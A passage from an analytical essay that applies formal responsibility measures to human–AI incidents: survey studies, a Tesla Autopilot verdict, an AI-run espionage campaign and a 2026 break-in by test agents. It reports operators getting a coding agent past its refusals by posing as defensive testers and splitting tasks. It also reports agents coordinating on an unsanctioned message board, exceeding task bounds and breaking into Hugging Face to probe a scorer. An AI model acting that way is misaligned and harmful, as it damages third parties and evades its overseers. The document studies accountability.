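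Splitting the AI into a model and a tool had a larger effect. When the user had only asked for money, his rating fell to 25, well below either earlier figure. Carro and Lagnado compare this with overdetermined outcomes, where each party's responsibility shrinks, but this outcome was not overdetermined, because removing either the model or the tool would have kept the bank safe. Degrees of responsibility stay at 1 when an investigator splits a necessary cause into two necessary parts. The user's Shapley share does fall, to a third, which is one of that measure's less attractive features, and his rating fell too. His rating did not fall when he had ordered the hack. The tool was rated higher than the model in both stories, perhaps because it was closer to the loss, but the difference was statistically significant only when the user had left the means open.

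### Automated cars

Most of the other evidence concerns cars. Awad, Levine and colleagues (*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, 2020) described crashes in which a main driver and a standby driver, each either a human or a machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved. Only the standby driver's act was a but-for cause, and participants' ratings largely matched this. On a 100-point scale combining blame and causation, the driver who erred got about 83 and the other about 19. The ratings did not differ reliably depending on which driver was the machine.

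In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene. As in the basic case, either driver could have prevented the death, so both have a degree of 1. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. They rated a machine in the main role 57 when its partner was human and 68 when its partner was another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases. The gap between human and machine was under 3 points in a nationally representative American sample of 2,000 people who read realistic news stories.

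In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that when a driver acted alone, participants gave automated vehicles more blame and higher causal ratings than human drivers who made the same mistakes. Participants thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake, so the difference was not due to expecting machines to drive better. They may hold machines to a higher standard. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, tested 2,647 people, who also blamed automated vehicles more when the story left out the details of the accident. The driver's intention and effort to prevent the accident were important to their judgements.

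Part of this conflict may depend on whether the story includes a human who also erred. In the car and bank stories, people were harder on the human when both human and machine erred, but they were harder on the machine when they judged a lone driver. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Carro and Lagnado cite a study by Stuart and Kneer in which a robot got less blame than a human or a company for the same decision about farming, and one by Qiao and others that found little difference between AI and humans in healthcare. Telling a court that "people blame machines less" would therefore reflect only some of the findings.

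Franklin and colleagues also varied how hard the situation was. Average causal ratings were about 77 out of 100 in simple situations, 63 in unfamiliar ones and 50 in complicated ones. If a better reaction would have prevented each crash, the driver's degree is 1 in all three kinds of situation. The ratings seem to reflect the driver's control better than the degree does here, because a driver in a complicated situation has less chance of avoiding a crash.

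### Missing information or bias

When a calculation and a judgement disagree, the formula may leave out something relevant, or the judgement may be biased. Difficulty seems to be a relevant factor that the formula leaves out. Knowledge does too, but the degree of responsibility is designed to exclude it, and an investigator can report blameworthiness alongside. Who chose the hacking also matters, but an investigator can record this by deciding which parties get a decision variable, without changing the formula.

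The effect of describing the AI in two parts is harder to defend. The user's rating fell by at least 17 points, even though he made the same request and the same bank lost its money. A user's lawyer could exploit this by explaining the AI's architecture to the jury in detail.

Participants may have rated the person higher than the AI for obeying an order to hack a bank because they assumed that a person could refuse and an AI couldn't. But many AI models do refuse such requests. Researchers could test this explanation by telling participants that the AI had refused similar orders before. If the gap in ratings remained, the explanation would look weak.

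Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient on carmakers when a human and a machine both err, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when courts blamed crashes on driver error and manufacturers had little reason to build safer cars. Their worry is reasonable, but the ratings don't establish a bias because nothing in the stories determines how much blame the machine deserved. Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that the reason for the gap is unknown.

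Evidence of bias has to come from outside the ratings. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* provides some, since drivers struggle to take over immediately when the automation fails, yet people still hold them primarily responsible. If measurements show that even an attentive driver could rarely have reacted in time, a high rating is wrong as a measure of the driver's control, however many people agree with it. The same applies to a supervisor who has three seconds to check each invoice. Her ability to catch forgeries can be tested by planting some among the invoices, but not by surveying people's judgements.

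Carro and Lagnado did not measure perceived control, but they suggest that participants may have assumed that humans keep ultimate control over AI. If so, a formula adjusted to fit the ratings would build in that assumption and would still assign responsibility to people based on control they had lost.

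## Applying the measures to three incidents

Real incidents are more complicated than the invoice example, which has one loss, a handful of parties and equations that nobody disputes. For each of the three incidents below, we present a small model, calculate the degrees and shares that follow from it, and make at least one change to the model to see how much the results change. The calculations are illustrations; the models leave out a great deal, and no court or investigator has adopted them.

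### The 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida

One night in 2019, a man driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo dropped his phone and reached down for it. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had his foot on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. A couple were standing next to it, according to DW. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was injured.

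In August 2025 a Miami jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Michigan Public (2025) gave the total against Tesla as $243 million. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) put its part of the compensatory damages at $42.3 million, which implies that the jury valued the harm at about $128 million. The other $200 million is punitive damages, which are meant to punish and which Tesla alone must pay. Tesla therefore owes about 74% of all the money awarded, although the jury assigned it 33% of the fault. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and Tesla said it would appeal.

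Autopilot is the AI component here, Tesla is the configurer and the driver is the supervisor. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot was defective in three ways: drivers could use it on roads it wasn't designed for, it did too little to keep them attentive, and the car braked automatically only for objects in its own lane. A small model can start with two of these:

- R: Tesla lets drivers use Autopilot on this road
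- D: the driver stops watching the road
- B: the car does not brake for the Tahoe
- K: the crash happens

with the equations

- D = R
- K = D and B

The equation D = R expresses the claim that the driver looked away because Autopilot was on. Setting any one of R, D or B to 0 prevents the crash, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

The Shapley value gives each of the three factors a third. Only D belongs to the driver, so he gets one third and Tesla gets two thirds, the reverse of the jury's split. If the investigator counts parties instead, the driver and Tesla are both necessary, so each gets half. Adding weak driver monitoring as a fourth necessary factor would cut the driver's share to a quarter. Tesla's lawyers could then list his speeding and his inattention as separate factors, if the crash required both. When an investigator counts factors, each side can lower its own share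 by splitting the other side's conduct into more of them.

#### Two disputed counterfactuals

Tesla disputed the model itself, arguing that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the crash at that speed. It also said the plaintiffs' own expert accepted that no comparable car could have stopped at the stop sign by itself. If the investigator compares the Model S with other cars of its year, B has no better alternative and becomes a background condition.

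The plaintiffs compared the Model S with a car that acted on what it detected. The Model S had registered the parked Tahoe, but in a mode that only collected data and could not apply the brakes. Tesla replied that cars that brake for objects outside their lane would also brake for things that aren't there and cause other crashes. This is a good argument against a general policy of such braking, but it doesn't show that braking would have failed to prevent this crash. A bigger problem for the plaintiffs is that the driver was pressing the accelerator, so their hypothetical car would have had to override him to brake.

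Tesla also denied that D = R. It said the driver would have reached for his phone with or without Autopilot, so blocking the system on that road would have changed nothing. Combining the two disputes gives four models:

| What the investigator accepts | Causes, each with a degree of 1 | Driver's share, counting factors | Driver's share, counting parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of Tesla's arguments | road permission, inattention, no braking | 1/3 | 1/2 |
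| No 2019 car could have braked | road permission, inattention | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| He would have looked away anyway | inattention, no braking | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both arguments | inattention | 1 | 1 |

The driver is a cause in every row, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla is a cause unless both of its arguments succeed. Counting parties gives the same split in the first three rows, which is a reason to prefer it to counting factors, though no row gives the driver 67%.

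Courts also handle doubt differently from the formulas. As Tesla points out, a Florida court must find for the defendant if a causal claim is at best evenly balanced. If an investigator sees a 40% chance that blocking Autopilot on that road would have kept the driver looking ahead, the formulas give Tesla's permission an expected degree of responsibility of 0.4, or 0.6 if the chance is 60%. A court would reject the causal claim at 40% and accept it in full at 60%.

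#### What the jury's percentages weigh

The jury divided fault, of which causation is only one part. The Restatement (Third) of Torts lists two factors for assigning such percentages. One is the strength of the causal connection between each party's conduct and the harm. The other is the nature of that conduct, including the party's awareness of the risk, its indifference to the risk, and any intent to cause the harm. Nothing in K = D and B represents awareness or indifference.

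The Florida jury heard evidence about both the driver's conduct and Tesla's. The driver used the road every week, knew that he had to brake for the stop sign himself, and had previously locked himself out of Autopilot by keeping his hands off the wheel. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said that the name "Autopilot" itself showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, Michigan Public reported. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had filled the trial with Elon Musk's statements, unrelated accidents and accusations about crash data. Evidence like that is little help in judging whether a different braking system would have stopped the car. It could be more useful for judging what Tesla knew or encouraged, though Tesla is right that it could also simply make jurors angry.

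Nobody can infer Tesla's causal contribution from the 33%. The jurors may have thought that Tesla was as much a cause as the driver but half as much at fault, or that it was a minor cause but behaved badly. A weighted Shapley value with a weight of 2 for the driver and 1 for Tesla reproduces the verdict, but the split then comes entirely from the weights rather than the causal model.

The jury assigned no percentage to Autopilot itself, because product liability law treats its behaviour as a feature of something Tesla designed. The plaintiffs therefore had to present the car's failure to brake as a flaw in Tesla's design. Tesla's 33% covers both what Autopilot did and what Tesla decided, without separating them. An engineer choosing what to repair would need them separated, though the plaintiffs would gain nothing from it.

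The driver was not a defendant at this trial, and Tesla owes only its own percentage of the compensation, much as under the partial liability that Kaiserman defends. The 67% assigned to the driver still matters to Tesla because it reduces Tesla's share to 33%. The split may also affect punitive damages, which Tesla says a pre-trial agreement caps at three times the compensatory damages. If the cap is based on Tesla's share alone, the total falls to $172 million, according to Michigan Public, but the plaintiffs say it is based on the full amount. On Tesla's reading, each percentage point of fault costs it about $5.1 million, of which only $1.3 million is compensation.

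The effect of the supervisor's fault on liability also depends on who was hurt. A commentary from Marquette Law School contrasts this case with the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver's side sued, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. In the Florida case, the victims were bystanders. The driver's fault reduced what Tesla had to pay them, but because the fault was not their own, it was no reason to deny them compensation altogether.

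None of these numbers measures how much control the driver had. Judging that would take data from many drivers on how often they stay alert while using Autopilot. Tesla said that an alert driver had plenty of time to avoid the crash, which is probably true. Five years after the crash, however, the US road safety regulator concluded that Tesla's system had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. If most drivers stop paying attention when the car steers itself, the driver's role starts to look like a moral crumple zone, although speeding and a dropped phone made this driver's situation much worse.

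A report on the crash could defend two causal findings: the driver's inattention was necessary for the crash, and so was at least one of Tesla's design decisions, unless both of Tesla's counterfactual arguments are right. It could also give a 50:50 split, which follows from causation alone when both parties were necessary. Anyone who changes that split to 67:33 should state that they are making a judgement about fault.

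### An espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after about thirty targets and got into a few. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

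The 80–90% figure is the AI's share of the work, which is different from its share of the responsibility, and it depends on what counts as work. Anthropic's full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, the hands-on part of an intrusion, and estimates the people's effort at 10–20% of the total. In one of the report's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If the two lower figures go together and the two upper figures go together, the person did 3–4% of the work by time. The human share would be smaller still if measured by requests to the model, which ran to thousands at the campaign's peak. It would be close to 100% if measured by decisions to escalate, because people approved the move from studying a target to attacking it and made the final choice of what to take.

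Anthropic also notes that it can see only how people used Claude. It would not have seen meetings about which organisations to target, or most of the work of building the system that ran the campaign. The 10–20% figure may therefore be too low even as a measure of human effort.

Now take one successful theft. Let P = 1 if people choose the target and start the campaign, W = 1 if the AI carries out the work, and H1 to H5 = 1 if people give each of five approvals. Assume that all of these were necessary for the theft, E:

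E = P and W and H1 and H2 and H3 and H4 and H5

Each of the seven has a degree of 1. The shares depend on the unit again:

| How the investigator counts | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate of work | 10–20% | 80–90% |
| Shapley value, seven factors | 86% | 14% |
| Shapley value, with the AI's work split into 100 necessary tasks | 6% | 94% |
| Shapley value, two parties | 50% | 50% |

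As the third row shows, measuring responsibility by share of work amounts to treating every small task as a separate necessary factor and giving each an equal share. An investigator who counts each of the people's decisions separately in this way, but not the AI's tasks, gets nearly the opposite answer.

The division of labour is an even poorer measure of control. The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack targeting 30 organizations* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that the attacks ran with essentially the click of a button. Clicking took almost no work, but the person who clicked decided whether an organisation would be attacked at all and could withhold approval later. The group could have automated another 9% of the work without losing any control over who was attacked, while giving up the approvals would have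 saved only a few minutes and reduced its control.

#### If the model had refused

The model so far compares the AI's work with no work. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, and the operators got round this by telling it that it was helping with defensive security tests and by giving it small tasks without the context. Suppose a refusal would only have sent them to another company's model. Anthropic thinks that its findings probably reflect how other leading models behave too, so this is plausible. With V for the other model's work:

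- V = not W
- E = P and W-or-V, plus the five approvals as before

This is the backup case again, so under Halpern's modified definition the degree of responsibility for Claude's work falls from 1 to 1/2, while the people's choices keep a degree of 1. If the Shapley calculation lets the other model step in, the AI's share falls from 1/2 to 0, because the people would have got the data without Claude. Holding V at 0 keeps the AI's share at 1/2.

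A human team is another possible replacement. Anthropic says the same work would have taken people vast amounts of time. A state could probably have spent that time on a single valuable target, in which case the AI made little difference to whether the theft happened. But without the AI, a campaign against thirty targets at once might not have happened. An investigator should therefore specify whether the outcome is one theft or the whole campaign before saying how much the AI contributed.

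Blameworthiness is sensitive in the same way. Suppose four of the thirty attempts succeeded and the operators had expected about that rate. Launching one attempt raised the probability of a theft from that target by 13 percentage points, so their blameworthiness for that theft is 0.13 before any discount for cost. Their blameworthiness for at least one theft across all thirty attempts is about 0.99, if the attempts are independent. The first figure seems low for spies, but the formula leaves out that they were trying to succeed, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat separately as intention.

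The number assigned to Claude depends on whose beliefs the investigator uses. If Claude accepted the story about defensive testing, it would have put the chance of a theft near zero. A standard might require a model to notice when a long series of harmless-looking tasks adds up to an intrusion. But each task looked legitimate in isolation, so such a standard would probably apply more naturally to whoever can see the whole series.

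The measures also apply to Anthropic, which trained and supplied the model, watched for misuse and could close accounts. If detecting the group sooner would have prevented a particular theft, Anthropic's failure to do so is another but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and a three-party Shapley value assigns a third each to Anthropic, the AI and the operators. This is absurd as a statement about blame, because a deceived supplier gets the same share as the spies who deceived it. The shares are equal because the measure considers only whether each party's conduct was necessary for the theft.

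A report could say that the AI carried out most of the hands-on work, and that people chose the targets and could have stopped each theft at several points. Both statements rest on Anthropic's account, but neither requires a percentage. The share of work is still useful for estimating how many attacks one person could run. If each run needs ten minutes of a person's attention for every four hours the AI works, one person could in principle keep about 24 runs going. That figure should matter much more than the degrees of responsibility to a defender who wants to know how many attacks to expect.

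### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the platform knew whose agents they were, described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". This appears to be correct as a description of who did the work. Measured by work, the AI's share is 100%, and no human decision is counted.

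The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Each was supposed to work alone on its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators came from the evaluation organisation METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

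#### One agent among 700

How responsible was each of the 700? Suppose the break-in needed at least m of them and that it made no difference which. For one agent to become decisive, exactly m − 1 others must take part, so 700 − m of the others have to drop out. Then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (701 − m)

The Shapley value can also include OpenAI as one necessary party. OpenAI adds the whole loss if it joins after at least m agents. This happens in (701 − m)/701 of the orders, so that fraction is OpenAI's share, and the agents together get the remaining m/701.

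| Agents needed (m) | Degree of each agent | Shapley share of all agents together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/700 | 0.1% |
| 350 | 1/351 | 49.9% |
| 690 | 1/11 | 98.4% |
| 700 | 1 | 99.9% |

The top row repeats the many-copies result. The rows below show that the agents' total can take almost any value, depending on a number that no log records.

Wijk and colleagues provide some evidence about m. They found that single agents made the key advances and others then reproduced them. They also think that one agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably would not have reached some of the milestones that the agents reached in their wider effort. These findings suggest that m is above 1 but far below 700, and that a few agents mattered much more than the rest. If no other agent would have made a particular advance, the agent that made it has a degree of 1 for everything that depended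 on that advance. If another agent would have made the same advance soon afterwards, the degree falls to 1/2 under the modified version.

Counting messages would be a poor substitute, because one coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active but was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that opted out are just as hard to score. At least one recognised the activity as malicious and stayed away. Its refusal did not change the outcome, and if the break-in needed only a few agents, almost no other agent's refusal would have changed it either.

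Treating the agents as one block avoids most of this. OpenAI launched them for the same set of tests, and about 95% ran on the same internal research model, so a single decision could have stopped nearly all of them. The block and OpenAI then each get half, whatever the value of m. OpenAI answers for both halves, since it built the models, set up the tests and was supposed to be watching. The split between OpenAI and its agents would therefore hardly matter to anyone claiming compensation.

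#### The operator's choices

OpenAI's technical report describes the company's main choices that may have affected the outcome. OpenAI ran the tests with some safeguards turned off, so that the results would show what the models could do. The tests included tasks that may have been impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about earlier test agents, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7. The break-in happened between July 11 and 13.

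The restart is the easiest to judge. Without it, these agents would not have been running that week, so it passes the but-for test and has a degree of 1.

The effect of the June 27 advice is less clear. Had the staff stopped the run, OpenAI might have made repairs and restarted within a few days, as it did in July. The break-in could then have happened anyway, in which case the advice made no difference. But if stopping had led to a full review of how the agents were communicating, the advice was decisive. According to OpenAI, even after the July outage the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. This makes the first possibility more likely than it might seem, so a report should not list the June advice as a cause without evidence of what would have happened if the staff had stopped the run.

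OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. "Confluence" can sound like an excuse. But if the break-in needed all three, then

break-in = impossible tasks and persistence and messages

and each has a degree of 1, so removing any one of them would have been enough. OpenAI could influence all three, through the choice of tasks, the training of the models and the design of the shared systems. The rarity of the combination affects blameworthiness, because it lowers the probability that OpenAI should have assigned to the outcome beforehand. It does nothing to reduce the degrees.

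The investigator must also decide whose knowledge counts, because the formulas don't specify this. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and getting disallowed internet access in late May, and the responders in June had linked similar activity to the tests. The leaders did not know how much this mattered. Restarting looked fairly safe given what the leaders believed, but a good deal riskier given everything that someone in the company had already seen. For an organisation, it seems better to count everything its people had seen, since otherwise a company could lower its blameworthiness by not passing warnings up to its leaders.

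#### What the safeguards would have changed

In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

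This doesn't quite establish that leaving out the safeguards was decisive. A hundredfold reduction would have left about 7 of the 700 participants. The unknown m matters here too, because the safeguards would almost certainly have prevented the break-in if it needed 50 agents, but seven might have been enough if it needed only one. The estimate of seven is probably too high, since agents drew each other in through the message board and a smaller group would have recruited fewer. But OpenAI measured a general tendency in later experiments and did not rerun the incident.

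The result also depends on which alternative the test is compared with. A test with every safeguard switched on would not have measured what OpenAI wanted to know. The fairer comparison is the same test in an environment the agents could not leave, or no test until such an environment existed. Assuming either would have prevented the break-in, the choice that deserves a degree of 1 is running agents without safeguards in an environment they could leave. Listing only "no safeguards" would lead people to fix the wrong problem.

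#### Whether the agents made decisions

OpenAI could treat the agents as mechanisms that passed on its own choices, or as decision-makers whose behaviour nobody intended. Under Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the agents count as decision-makers if they would have acted differently had their actions had different effects. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that it did not, so many agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out. An agent that knew this would have had much less reason to join the attack. If reruns confirmed this, the agents should be given decision variables.

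That would not move responsibility away from OpenAI. Its review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exceeding the bounds of a task, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Starting the causal model at training adds OpenAI's training decisions as another possible cause. But reruns may be difficult because OpenAI locked the research model away after the incident, and the outside investigators could not query it.

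There is also more evidence about the agents than about the people who ran the tests. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on a scope that covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's response, its safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions. OpenAI's own account is the main source on the decisions of the people who ran the tests.

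On that evidence, a report could defend the findings that the restart on July 7 was a but-for cause and that an environment the agents could not leave would have prevented the break-in. It could also say that the agents' joint participation was necessary, but it could not quantify a typical agent's responsibility without knowing m. An investigator who could request one more document should choose the record of who approved the restart and what they had been told, because it would help divide responsibility more than rereading the agents' messages.
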